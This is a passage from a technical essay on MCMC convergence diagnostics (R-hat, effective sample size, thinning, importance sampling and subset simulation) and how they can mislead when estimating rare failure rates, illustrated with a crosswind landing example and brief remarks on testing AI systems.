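Some testers thin their chains, keeping only every tenth or hundredth draw, in the hope of getting independent draws. In the 0.98 example, keeping every tenth draw leaves 1,000 draws with an ESS of about 101, practically the same as before thinning. Keeping every hundredth leaves 100 draws with an ESS of about 77. The *Posterior Analysis* chapter of Stan's reference manual gives saving memory as the only reason to thin.

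Thinning can also hide a sampling problem. Vehtari and colleagues ran four chains of 400,000 steps on a standard test model of treatment effects in eight schools, discarded the first half of each and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and ESS then showed no problem, but the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the one they got after rewriting the same model in a form that is easier to sample. All four chains had failed to explore the same narrow region. The full chains would have shown more of the long pauses that occur when a chain has trouble entering such a region.

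### Bulk, tail and single events

Current software reports two versions of ESS. Bulk ESS applies the formula to the rank-normalised draws, with each chain split in half, and measures how well the chains have sampled the centre of the distribution. Like rank-normalised R-hat, it works even when the target has infinite variance, but it does not give the standard error of the ordinary mean.

Tail ESS measures how well the draws estimate the extremes of a distribution. To find the ESS for the 5% quantile, the software replaces each draw with 1 if it lies at or below that quantile and 0 otherwise, then applies the ESS formula to the zeros and ones. It does the same at the 95% quantile and reports the smaller value. Vehtari and colleagues sampled 50 independent Cauchy quantities with four chains of 1,000 draws each, and the lowest tail ESS was 34. When they rewrote the model in terms of quantities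 without heavy tails, the lowest bulk ESS was 2,848. In their simulations of faulty chains, bulk ESS failed to detect a chain with too little spread, and they recommend tail ESS for this fault.

The same replacement by zeros and ones gives the ESS for the probability of any event. If the event has probability p under the target, the standard error of its estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/ESS). Dividing this by p gives the relative error, which follows the same formula as in direct sampling, with ESS in place of the number of trials. Gusts above 5 make up about 0.9% of the failures in the upper tail, so an ESS of 400 for that event leaves a relative error of about 52%. Reducing it to 10% would take an ESS of about 11,000. Estimating the share of an uncommon kind of failure therefore takes far more draws than estimating the average failure.

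In *Convergence and efficiency diagnostics for Markov Chains*, a documentation page for Stan's R interface, Burkner and Vehtari advise that bulk and tail ESS each be at least about 100 per chain. With four chains that makes 400, the minimum that Vehtari and colleagues set because their experience and simulations showed it was usually enough for a stable estimate of the standard error. At 400, the standard error is still 5% of σ, and whether that is small enough depends on the use.

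They also recommend plotting ESS against the number of draws. In a chain that mixes well, doubling the draws roughly doubles the ESS. If the ESS levels off or falls, running the chain longer is unlikely to solve the problem. ESS can fall when one chain reaches a mode that the others have not visited, because the draws then differ more between chains.

### A separate value for every quantity

ESS is computed separately for each monitored quantity, and the same draws can have a high ESS for one and a very low ESS for another. Suppose the tester of the landing aircraft monitors severity, defined as how far the crosswind exceeds the limit on whichever side the aircraft leaves the runway. The average severity is 0.226 in the upper tail and 0.217 in the lower, and the spread is almost the same in both. If the tester runs four chains of 10,000 draws, with two stuck in each tail, R-hat for severity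 is about 1.00 and its ESS is about 2,800. Both would pass any usual threshold, although R-hat for the crosswind itself is about 24. The estimated average severity is also nearly correct. But because the tester started two chains in each tail, the chains put half of the failures in each, when the true shares are 70% and 30%.

For the shares, what counts is how often the chains cross between tails. Suppose a better sampler does cross, and that its chance of crossing at each step depends only on which tail it is in. If a proportion p of the failures is in the upper tail, the ESS for p is approximately

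ESS ≈ (number of crossings in either direction) / (4p(1 − p))

With p = 0.7, each crossing adds about 1.2 effective draws. A chain of 10,000 draws with ten crossings could have an ESS of 700 for severity but only 12 for the share, which would give the share a standard error of 13 percentage points. Reaching an ESS of 400 for the share would take about 340 crossings. The tester can count crossings after sorting the draws by failure mode, but only between modes that at least one chain has found.

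According to the Stan chapter, it is not acceptable to monitor only some of a model's quantities, because convergence is a property of the whole chain. If one quantity has not converged, that is evidence against every estimate from the chain, including those whose own diagnostics look good.

### What an R-hat threshold implies

R-hat and ESS are closely related. B/n estimates the variance of a single chain's mean. If m chains have a total effective sample size of ESS, each contributes ESS/m effective draws, so the variance of one chain's mean is mσ²/ESS. Substituting this into the R-hat formula, with W close to σ², gives the result that Vats and Knudson derived:

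R-hat = √((n − 1)/n + m/ESS) ≈ √(1 + m/ESS)

Solving for the number of effective draws per chain gives ESS/m ≈ 1/(R-hat² − 1). The right-hand column below gives the standard error of an average over four chains.

| R-hat | Effective draws per chain | Standard error with four chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.33σ |
| 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.23σ |
| 1.05 | 9.8 | 0.16σ |
| 1.01 | 50 | 0.07σ |
| 1.001 | 500 | 0.02σ |

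A threshold of 1.01 therefore requires about ten times as many effective draws as 1.1. Current software splits each chain in half, so m counts half-chains and 1.01 corresponds to about 50 effective draws per half-chain, or 100 per chain. The recommended minimum ESS is also 100 per chain, so the two rules are about equally strict for chains that mix properly.

Vats and Knudson's threshold of about 1.001 for three chains comes from requiring the 95% confidence interval for the mean to be at most 0.1σ wide. The width is 2 × 1.96σ/√ESS, so the ESS must be at least 1,537, which gives an R-hat of 1.000976.

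The relation is exact for their own version of R-hat, which estimates the variance of a chain's mean by cutting each chain into many batches and measuring how much the batch means vary. The usual R-hat estimates this variance from only the m chain means. With four chains, the standard deviation of B is about 80% of its expected value, so the ESS implied by a single R-hat is very rough. They tested both versions on five chains with a lag-one correlation of 0.95, stopping each run once R-hat fell below the threshold for 1,537 effective draws. That takes about 12,000 steps per chain by the ESS formula. Over 500 repetitions with the usual R-hat, some runs stopped almost immediately and others only after more than 30,000 steps, while runs with their version stopped much closer to the correct length. ESS estimated from autocorrelations is therefore a better guide to precision than the usual R-hat.

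The relation between R-hat and ESS holds only when both are computed on the same quantity, so R-hat for the crosswind doesn't give the ESS for severity or for the share of one mode.

### The effective sample size of importance weights

Importance sampling has an effective sample size too, with the same name and a different formula. If the draws have weights w₁, …, w_N, it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

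The effective sample size equals N if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The draws are independent, so there is no autocorrelation to account for, and the formula measures only how uneven the weights are. Owen (2018) derives it in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* by treating the weights as fixed numbers attached to independent values with equal variance. He then points out that the weights are not fixed, because each depends on the same draw as the value it multiplies.

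Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. He first sampled with all ten tasks four times longer on average. The 10,000 draws had an ESS of 4.9, and a single draw held 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and took 200,000 draws. The estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1% and an ESS of about 7,470. The low ESS was a useful warning in the first attempt, but in the second the ESS greatly understated the precision. Owen calculates that the variance fell by a factor of about 1,200, so direct sampling would have needed about 240 million draws for the same accuracy.

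Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace such errors to the approximations behind the formula. The true effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated, but the approximations remove that quantity from the formula. The formula always gives a value between 1 and N, although the true value can be close to zero for a very poor proposal and far above N for a very good one. The formula also ignores where the draws are. Some samplers periodically resample, copying draws in proportion to their weights and then making all the weights equal. The formula then gives N, even if all N draws are copies of one input.

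Both kinds of ESS can be high in the crosswind example even when no draw has reached the lower tail. For a normal tail beyond 4, Owen suggests drawing 4 plus an exponential random number with mean 1/4. Every draw is then a failure in the upper tail, and the weights are nearly equal. A thousand draws have an ESS of about 990 and give a standard error of 0.3%. But the estimated failure probability is 30% too low, as it was with the normal proposal centred on 4.

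With four Metropolis chains of 10,000 draws, all started at 4.1, the effective sample size for the crosswind is about 2,800. The crosswind draws average 4.23 with a standard error of 0.004, but the average over the whole failure distribution is 1.66, so the estimate is off by more than 600 times its standard error.

A stricter threshold would not have caught this problem. Vats and Knudson ran five chains on a target with two equally probable peaks, at 0 and 10, and started them all at 0. After 4,100 steps the chains met a threshold of 1.0016, equivalent to about 1,500 effective draws, but none had reached the peak at 10.

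Adaptive samplers can make the same mistake. Owen gives an example with two independent normal disturbances, where a failure occurs if either exceeds 6. The sampler starts at the origin and moves its proposal in ten rounds of 1,000 draws, each time towards the most extreme draws of the previous round. It ends up at one of the two failure regions and underestimates the failure probability by about half. Owen's remedy is to build the proposal from several distributions, one for each failure mode "that we know of".

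## How chains can agree without having converged

R-hat compares chains with one another because the tester has no independent draws from the failure distribution to compare them with. Chains agree when they have all converged, but they also agree when they have all missed the same failure mode, or when the monitored quantity has the same distribution in every mode. With many chains, R-hat can be close to 1 even though one chain disagrees with the rest.

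### No chain starts near a failure mode

Suppose a chain visits a certain failure mode only if it starts there, and each starting point has a 5% chance of landing in it. The chance that m chains all miss the mode is 0.95ᵐ, which is 81% for four chains and 19% for 32. The tester needs 59 chains for a 95% chance that at least one starts there. When every chain misses the mode, R-hat is near 1 for every quantity, as long as the chains sample the other failures well.

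If each chain has a small chance s of starting in a particular mode, it takes about 3/s chains to have a 95% chance that at least one of them starts there. If the mode attracts one start in a hundred, it takes 299 chains.

The chance s depends on how the tester finds starting points and can differ greatly from the mode's share of the failure probability. In the two-tail example, if a tester started four chains at the first four failures found by direct sampling, all four would start in the upper tail 24% of the time and in the lower tail 0.8% of the time, so about one run in four would pass R-hat with a tail missing. Starting every chain at the most likely failure (here x = 4), the point that Lipkis and Agogino search for, would be worse because adding more chains would not help.

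Overdispersed starting points are meant to keep chains from agreeing before they have converged, but the tester can't confirm that the points are spread widely enough without knowing where the failures are. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics* (Cowles and Carlin, 1996) lists this difficulty among the main criticisms of R-hat.

### The monitored quantity is the same in every mode

In the crosswind example, severity (the distance past the failure threshold) has almost the same distribution in both tails, with averages only 0.04 standard deviations apart. With two chains stuck in each tail, the R-hat for severity therefore settles at about 1.0003 however long the chains run, compared with about 24 for the crosswind. Folding doesn't reveal the problem either, because the standard deviations of severity in the two tails differ by only 4%. The failure indicator is constant, so its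 R-hat is undefined.

Testers have good reason to monitor a quantity like severity, because it is a single number that the simulator already computes, while an input may contain thousands of numbers. But different failures can be equally severe. Two aircraft can pass equally close whether the avoidance program told one to climb too late or to descend too early, and a classifier can give the same harmfulness score to two quite different kinds of text.

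According to Cowles and Carlin, Gelman and Rubin suggested applying R-hat to −2 times the logarithm of the target density to summarize all the variables together. In the crosswind example, this gives an R-hat of about 1.12 with two chains in each tail, and about 1.09 with three in the upper tail and one in the lower. A threshold of 1.01 would flag both cases, and a threshold of 1.1 would flag only the first. R-hat is this high only because the tails happen to start at different distances from zero, one at 4 and the other at −4.2. If the aircraft left the runway at 4 and −4, the log density would have the same distribution in both tails and its R-hat would approach 1.

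### One stray chain among many

Suppose m long chains have the same variance and all but one have the same mean. The mean of the stray chain is d standard deviations away, measured by the spread within a chain. The squared deviations of the chain means add up to d²(1 − 1/m), in units of W. Dividing by m − 1 gives a B/n of d²/m, so

R-hat ≈ √(1 + d²/m)

The same disagreement therefore gives a smaller R-hat with more chains. The table shows how far one chain can be from the others before R-hat reaches the threshold.

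| Number of chains | Largest d that passes at 1.1 | Largest d that passes at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose a mode holds 30% of the failure distribution and lies 2.5 standard deviations from the rest, but only one of 32 chains starts there. R-hat is 1.09, below the 1.1 cutoff, so the chains pass the check. But the mode holds only 3% of the pooled draws, and the estimated average of the monitored quantity is off by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

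The basic formula still detects a single chain that is very far from the rest. If 31 chains are in the upper tail of the crosswind example and one is in the lower, d is about 40 and R-hat is about 7. Ranking removes this protection, because the stray chain's draws get the lowest ranks no matter how far away they are. With one stray chain among 32, the rank-normalised, folded and split R-hat is at most about 1.095. A tester who combines current software with the old threshold of 1.1 would therefore miss the stray chain. The 1.01 threshold would catch it unless there were more than about 500 chains.

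Adding chains makes it more likely that at least one finds a mode, but harder to notice when only one does. If each of 32 chains has a 5% chance of starting in the mode, there is a 19% chance that none does and a 33% chance that exactly one does. If the mode is far from the rest of the distribution, the rank-normalised R-hat passes at a threshold of 1.1 in both cases, which together have a 52% chance of occurring. At a threshold of 1.01, it passes only when every chain has missed the mode.

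### One long chain or several

In 1992, *Statistical Science* published Gelman and Rubin's paper next to Geyer's *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, which opposed running several chains. Geyer (1992) argued that runs that are too short cannot give valid results, and that one run is sufficient if it is long enough.

*A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security* (Gelman and Rubin, 1992) takes its best example in favour of several chains from the Ising model, a physicist's model of a magnet. Each site on a 100 by 100 grid points up or down, and neighbouring sites tend to point the same way. Gelman and Rubin sampled the model with the Gibbs sampler, an MCMC method that redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. They monitored the correlation between neighbours, which has a mean of nearly 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.01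 under the target distribution.

In an Ising model, which Gelman and Rubin considered typical of the problems for which people use MCMC, one chain started with every site pointing in a random direction. In a plot of the first 500 steps, it seemed to have settled after about 300, but the next 1,500 steps showed that it had not. By step 2,000 it again looked settled. A second chain, started with all the sites aligned, also looked settled by step 2,000, but at a higher correlation. Neither chain had converged, but this was not visible from either one alone. The target has a single, roughly bell-shaped peak in the monitored quantity, so the cause was slow movement rather than separate modes.

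Geyer accepted that chains which disagree are too short, but he objected to concluding that chains which agree are long enough. He wrote that "no comfort should be taken from the agreement of multiple runs". His example was a "witch's hat" distribution, which has a broad flat brim and a sharp peak. A Gibbs sampler changes one coordinate at a time, so it can jump from the brim to the peak only when all the other coordinates already line up with the peak. Suppose there are ten coordinates and the peak covers 5% of the range of each. A random point on the brim then has a chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of having nine coordinates lined up with the peak. Chains with random starting points would nearly all stay on the brim and agree, even if the peak held most of the probability.

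He also thought that Gelman and Rubin's method relied more on good starting points than on the chains converging, and that anyone with such good starting points would do better to use them for importance sampling. Gelman and Rubin advised locating the peaks with an optimiser first, but the optimiser may also miss some. Running several chains also wastes more steps on burn-in. As Cowles and Carlin describe this argument, the last 9,000 steps of a single chain of 10,000 are probably closer to the target distribution than any steps in ten chains of 1,000.

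How much each chain's length matters depends on how chains reach the missing mode. Suppose a chain in the upper tail crosses to the lower tail with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step. One chain of 40,000 steps fails to cross about 1.8% of the time. If four chains of 10,000 steps all start in the upper tail, the chance that none of them crosses is the same, because they also make 40,000 attempts in total. But if a chain must first take 15,000 steps through intermediate failures, only the 40,000-step chain can reach the lower tail. When the chance of crossing is as small as in the original crosswind example, no feasible chain is long enough, so the tester finds the lower tail only by starting a chain in it.

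Geyer's paper contains an unintended example of a long run that failed to reveal a problem. To check a warning that Gelman and Rubin's method had given in one of their own examples, he ran a chain for a million steps and saw no sign of trouble. In a note added just before publication, he reported that he had entered part of the model wrongly. The distribution he was sampling had infinite total mass, so there was nothing for the chain to converge to. For a million steps, the chain had stayed in a region that looked very much like the correct answer. Starting it with one variance at about 10⁻⁶ exposed the problem, but Geyer noted that nobody would be likely to try such a small value without already suspecting a fault there.

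In a 2013 blog post about the dispute, *A tale of two discussion papers*, Gelman says he thinks the two sides talked past each other because they had different problems. He wanted a routine check for the many small and medium-sized models that an applied statistician fits. Geyer was working on a few hard problems one at a time, particularly estimating normalising constants. Gelman writes that for those problems "my method would not suffice", because Geyer needed direct evidence that the chain was exploring the whole space. A failure probability is the normalising constant of the unscaled failure distribution, so by Gelman's own account a good R-hat is not enough when estimating a failure rate.

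Geyer restated his position in a later handbook chapter, *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. He uses the term pseudo-convergence for a chain that appears to have reached its target but has reached only the part near its starting point. Comparing several chains reveals this if at least one starts in each such part. A user who knows nothing about the target except what the chains have shown cannot arrange that, and in that case Geyer calls the comparison "worse than useless" because it creates false confidence. He also points out that the theorems behind diagnostics show that a converged chain will probably pass, whereas the user needs to know that a chain that has not converged will probably fail. He advises running a chain at least overnight, and says that people with complicated problems have seen samplers reach a new region after weeks of apparent convergence.

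The choice between one chain and several is less clear-cut than it used to be. Vats and Knudson's version of R-hat can be computed from a single chain, although it would also be near 1 for a chain stuck in one tail. Margossian and Gelman's *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* treats the number of chains as one of three settings to choose, along with the lengths of the burn-in and sampling phases.

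### Thirteen diagnostics compared

By 1996 statisticians had proposed many alternatives to R-hat. Cowles and Carlin reviewed thirteen diagnostics and tested most of them on two artificial target distributions whose true shape they knew, leaving out three that they judged too complicated for general use.

The more revealing target had two equally probable peaks in three dimensions, six standard deviations apart on each variable. Cowles and Carlin ran nine chains of 1,000 steps from starting points evenly spaced between one side of the upper peak and the far side of the lower one. Each chain stayed near one of the two peaks. For five chains whose starting points spanned the whole range, R-hat was 6.09. The four chains with the highest starting points were all stuck at the same peak, and their R-hat was 1.08, which would have passed the 1.1 and 1.2 thresholds used at the time.

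The diagnostics that examine one chain at a time did worse. Geweke's test, which compares the average of an early part of a chain with the average of a late part, passed all four of the chains with the highest starts and one of the five widely spread chains. Heidelberger and Welch's single-chain test passed two of the four and one of the five. Like R-hat, two other methods that compare several chains detected the problem when the starts surrounded both peaks but missed it when they surrounded only one.

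The other target had a single peak, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between its three variables, and the diagnostics disagreed. After 500 steps, R-hat for one variable was 1.23. One method clearly indicated that the chains had converged by step 150, while another clearly indicated that they had not. Cowles and Carlin think the methods were partly measuring different things. A chain can soon reach the point where each new draw comes from the target, but still need many more steps to cover the target well enough for a good estimate.

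Cowles and Carlin (1996) concluded that every convergence diagnostic they tested can miss the kind of failure it was designed to detect. They still use diagnostics, typically running three to five chains from widely spread starting points and plotting them together with R-hat and the autocorrelation between successive draws. But they consider fully automatic monitoring unsafe. This matters for AI testing, where a script may run chains on hundreds of systems or prompts without anyone looking at the plots.

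### Stopping when the check passes

A diagnostic can also bias an estimate even when the chains have converged. Many users run a chain until it passes a check, then compute their estimate from the same draws. *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics* (Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal, 1997) showed that this practice favours some results over others.

In the easiest case, a chain's draws are all independent and come from the target. The user divides the draws into batches of equal size, stops as soon as two successive batch means differ by less than a small tolerance ε, and reports the later mean. Let f be the probability density of a batch mean. The chance that one batch mean falls near x is proportional to f(x), and the chance that the next falls within ε of it is about 2εf(x). The chance of stopping near x is therefore proportional to f(x)². If k successive batch means must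 agree, the density of the reported mean is proportional to f(x)ᵏ. The result is the same if the user compares batches from separate chains, which is closer to what R-hat does.

Squaring a normal density halves the variance of the reported mean without moving its centre, but squaring a skewed density moves the centre. Suppose the monitored quantity is usually close to zero but occasionally large, following a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 10. Means of ten draws then follow an exponential distribution with density e⁻ˣ. Its square is proportional to e⁻²ˣ, which has a mean of 0.5, so on average the user reports half the true value. The bias is downward because low batch means are more common than high ones and so match each other more often. With batches of 1,000 draws, the bias falls to 0.5%.

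Cowles and colleagues then tested Geweke's diagnostic on realistic models. They ran 300 chains of 1,000 steps on a model of the breaking strength of yarn. Every chain started with a draw from the target, so there was nothing to discard. Whenever a chain failed the test, they removed its first 10% or 25% and tested again, as users often do. This removed draws from 41 to 49 of the chains, depending on the version of the test. In those chains, the mean squared error of the estimated average strength was 33% to 125% higher than for all 300 chains, and the intervals were slightly too narrow. On a target with two strongly correlated variables, the mean squared error was two to four times as large.

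One recommendation is to use trial runs to decide how many steps to discard, then fix that number before starting a fresh run and use only the fresh run for the estimate. This removes the selection effect of choosing the cutoff from the same run that produces the estimate, but a fresh run from the same kind of starting points can miss the same modes as the trial runs.

The effect is much larger when chains are stuck in separate modes. Suppose the tester of the landing aircraft starts four chains at random failures, discards the whole run if R-hat for the crosswind is too high, and tries again until a run passes. A run passes only if all four chains are in the same tail, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240 for the upper tail and 0.3⁴ = 0.008 for the lower. Of the runs that pass, 97% contain only upper-tail failures and 3% contain only lower-tail failures. None contain both, because the tester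 discarded every run that found both tails. The percentages are the tails' true shares raised to the fourth power and rescaled, as happens when a user requires four batches to agree. Some tests of language models filter their runs in a similar way.

### How hard it is to certify convergence

Replacing R-hat with a better statistic can't solve the problem in general. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that no fast diagnostic works for every chain, unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false.

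The diagnostic receives far more information than R-hat uses. Its input includes the chain's complete rule, as a circuit that takes the current state and some random bits and returns the next state. It also receives a number of steps t and, in two of the three theorems, a correct upper bound on the chain's mixing time. The mixing time here is the number of steps after which the distance between the distributions from any two starting points is at most 1/4. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event.

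The diagnostic only has to distinguish chains that are clearly close to the target after t steps from chains that are still clearly far from it after ct steps, where c can be much larger than 1. For chains in between, either answer counts as correct, so the diagnostic doesn't have to measure the distance to the target exactly.

| What the diagnostic must decide | Is a bound on the mixing time given? | Result |
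|---|---|---|
| Whether the chain is close to its target from one given start | Yes | SZK-hard |
| Whether the chain has mixed from every start | Yes | coNP-hard |
| Whether the chain has mixed from every start | No | PSPACE-complete |

SZK, coNP and PSPACE are classes of computational problems. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. In the first two rows, a fast diagnostic's running time may also grow as a power of t and of the mixing-time bound. Computer scientists believe that all three classes contain problems with no fast solution. A PSPACE-complete problem is PSPACE-hard and also belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

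Detecting convergence can be hard even with a generous allowance for error. If the bound on the mixing time is 1,000t, then for a given start it is SZK-hard to distinguish a chain within 1/8 of its target after t steps from one that is more than 3/8 away after 70t steps.

The proof for a given starting state uses a chain that resembles a sampler with two failure modes. Its state is a string of bits and a counter from 1 to k. When the counter is 1, the chain replaces the string with a new one from a random generator, A. When the counter is 2, it uses another generator, B. Otherwise it keeps the string. The counter then takes a new random value. In the long run, half of the strings come from A and half from B.

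If the counter starts at 1, the first new string comes from A. If A and B produce the same distribution, the chain has reached its target after one step. If they never produce the same string, the distance to the target is 1/2 after one step and stays above 1/4 for about 0.35k steps. Deciding whether the chain has converged therefore means deciding whether A and B produce the same distribution, which was already known to be SZK-hard. If the conjecture about SZK is right, no fast procedure can distinguish the generators in every case where they differ. The severity example has the same difficulty on a small scale, since the two tails differ in crosswind but not in severity.

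The proof that mixing from every start is hard to check uses a chain that walks at random over all strings of n bits, changing one bit at a time. If the chain starts at a string that satisfies a given logical formula, it stays there for a very long time. If no string satisfies the formula, the chain mixes quickly. A diagnostic that could always distinguish these cases would reveal whether the formula has a solution, and showing that a formula has none is a standard coNP-hard problem. A chain that starts elsewhere is extremely unlikely to find a satisfying string, so its output gives almost no clue that one exists. In this construction, however, a satisfying string also has a negligible share of the target distribution, so missing it would not noticeably affect an estimate. The theorem for a given start is therefore more relevant to failure rates.

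The worst-case results of Bhatnagar and colleagues show that any fast diagnostic must fail on some chains, but not that it fails on most chains or on any particular one. A Metropolis chain on failing inputs is the kind of chain they consider, because a program can compute its next state by running the tested system on one candidate. The theorems don't establish whether the chain for a given controller or language model is one of the hard cases.

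A fast method can still detect many failures to converge. An R-hat of 24 on long chains shows that they disagree, however hard the general problem is. But a fast method can't guarantee in every case that chains which pass have converged.

The theorems also don't show that sampling itself is hard. If the tester has a bound on the mixing time and can run the chain for several times that long, the chain will be close to its target and the tester won't need a diagnostic. It is hard to show that a much shorter run is enough. But Bhatnagar and colleagues note that most applications have no useful bound. A user may not know whether a chain on 2¹⁰⁰ states mixes in 1,000 steps or in 2⁵⁰, which is about 10¹⁵.

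For some chains, mathematicians can prove a bound on how long the burn-in and the run need to be. Hobert and Jones explain in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that this requires a detailed study of the particular chain, so most users don't attempt it. When Cowles and Carlin reviewed such proofs, most of the bounds required runs several orders of magnitude longer than was practical. Geyer's chapter describes another exception called perfect sampling, which uses a Markov chain to produce independent draws exactly from the target. With enough draws, it will reach any region that holds an appreciable share of the probability. But it works only for chains whose structure meets strict mathematical conditions, and a tester who can only run the system and see whether it fails can't check them.

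## How failure samples become a failure rate

Even if a tester is certain that the chains have converged, draws from the failure distribution do not show how common failures are. Suppose that at a second airport the air is completely still on nine landings out of ten, and the crosswind follows the standard normal distribution on the tenth. Its failure probability is 4.50 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the two-tail example. Still air never pushes an aircraft off the runway, so failures at both airports have exactly the same distribution, and a tester could not tell the airports apart even with a million draws from it.

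### Linking failures to a known distribution

The missing number is the normalising constant, the total mass of the unscaled failure distribution f(x)p(x), which equals μ. To find it, an estimator has to compare the failure distribution with one whose constant is already known. One way is to choose a density h(x) that integrates to 1 and lies entirely inside the failing region, and then average h(x)/p(x) over the failure draws. For failing inputs π(x) = p(x)/μ, so the average is

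∫ (h(x)/p(x)) × (p(x)/μ) dx = 1/μ

For the crosswind, h could be uniform between 4 and 4.5. Perfect draws then give the correct rate, 4.50 × 10⁻⁵. If every chain is stuck in the upper tail, the estimate is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. If two of four chains are stuck in each tail, the estimate is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, 41% too high, because only half of the draws are in the upper tail instead of 70%. R-hat for severity is about 1.00 in that case, so chains can pass the check even when the wrong share of draws in each mode distorts the rate.

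When an input consists of thousands of numbers, a suitable h is about as hard to find as a good proposal for importance sampling. Most methods therefore start from the input distribution, whose constant is 1, and reach the failure distribution through a series of intermediate ones. Call their unscaled densities ρ₀, ρ₁, …, ρ_K, with ρ₀(x) = p(x) and ρ_K(x) = f(x)p(x), and call their total masses Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_K. Since Z₀ = 1 and Z_K = μ,

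μ = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1})

*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) gives the identity for computing each ratio: Z_k/Z_{k−1} is the average of ρ_k(x)/ρ_{k−1}(x) over draws from distribution k − 1. A Markov chain can supply those draws.

Each ratio is an average over a different distribution, so the chains have to sample every distribution properly. Errors in the ratios multiply. If each of five ratios is 10% too low, the estimated failure rate is 41% too low. The last average in this scheme uses draws from distribution K − 1, so the estimate uses no draws from the failure distribution. A good R-hat for chains run on the failure distribution is therefore no evidence about the rate.

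### Multilevel splitting step by step

Multilevel splitting chooses intermediate distributions that come closer and closer to failure. It dates from a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, and engineers mostly use a version from 2001 called subset simulation. The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close the system came to failing and is 0 or more exactly when it fails. The failure indicator can't serve as the score because it has the same value for a near miss as for an uneventful run. The procedure below follows Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*:

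1. Draw N inputs from p(x), run the system on each and compute the scores.
2. Set a threshold that a chosen fraction of the inputs reach, often one tenth. If that threshold would be above 0, use 0.
3. Record the fraction that reached it, and discard the other inputs.
4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N inputs again.
5. Move each copy by a number of Metropolis steps, rejecting any candidate whose score is below the threshold.
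6. Return to step 2 with the new population. Stop once the threshold is 0, and multiply the recorded fractions.

Here ρ_k is the input density restricted to scores above the k-th threshold. The ratio ρ_k/ρ_{k−1} is 1 for an input that survives and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average is the surviving fraction. Subset simulation differs slightly in steps 4 and 5. When one tenth of the inputs survive, it runs a chain of ten states from each survivor, counting the survivor itself, and keeps all ten.

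In the crosswind example, let the score be the distance past the nearer limit, which is negative for a safe landing. A population of 1,000 would typically pass through these thresholds:

| Threshold | Crosswinds that survive | Fraction surviving | Product so far | Upper tail's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1.55 or below −1.75 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ | 60% |
| 2 | above 2.49 or below −2.69 | 0.1 | 10⁻² | 64% |
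| 3 | above 3.21 or below −3.41 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 67% |
| 4 | above 3.81 or below −4.01 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 70% |
| 5 | above 4 or below −4.2 | 0.45 | 4.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 70% |

Subset simulation would need 4,600 simulated landings for this, with 1,000 at the start and 900 after each of the first four thresholds. Direct sampling with the same number of landings would most likely produce no failures.

The chains never have to cross from one tail to the other, because the first 1,000 landings are independent draws that cover both sides, and each survivor's copies start on the same side as the survivor. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) explains why the survivors also need no burn-in. If a population follows one intermediate distribution, the members that pass the next threshold already follow the next one. But if a population has lost a failure mode, the populations copied from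 it will lack that mode too, and running longer chains within the remaining mode will not bring it back.

The usual error estimate adds up the squared relative errors of the fractions:

δ² = Σ (1 − P_k)(1 + γ_k) / (N P_k)

P_k is the k-th fraction, and γ_k accounts for the correlation between draws in the same chain. The effective sample size for estimating P_k is N/(1 + γ_k). If the draws in the crosswind example were independent, every γ_k would be 0 and the relative error would be 19%. Direct sampling would need about 600,000 landings to reach the same error. Correlation makes the true error somewhat larger than 19%.

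### Losing a tail

Now suppose the simulator computes a different score. The aircraft's steering corrects almost perfectly for wind from one side until the crosswind reaches −4, then fails quickly, and the aircraft leaves the runway at −4.2. The score is −3 for every crosswind between −4 and 1, rises from −3 to 0 as the crosswind goes from −4 to −4.2, and is unchanged above 1. The failing inputs and their probabilities are the same as before.

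The first threshold now keeps crosswinds above 1.28 or below −4.02. Only about three landings in 100,000 fall below −4.02, so a population of 1,000 usually contains none. The later thresholds are 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and 31.7% of the last population fails. The estimate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability of the upper tail alone. The error formula gives 20% for independent draws, almost the same as the 19% for the run that kept both tails, so a reader can't tell from the reported error that 30% of the failures are missing.

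In about 3% of runs, one of the first 1,000 landings has a crosswind below −4.02. That landing then counts as a thousandth of all landings, although only about 0.003% of landings have such winds. The run's estimated failure rate is then near 5 × 10⁻⁴, more than ten times too high. The estimates still average about 4.50 × 10⁻⁵ over a very large number of runs, so the method can be right on average even though hardly any single run is close to the true rate.

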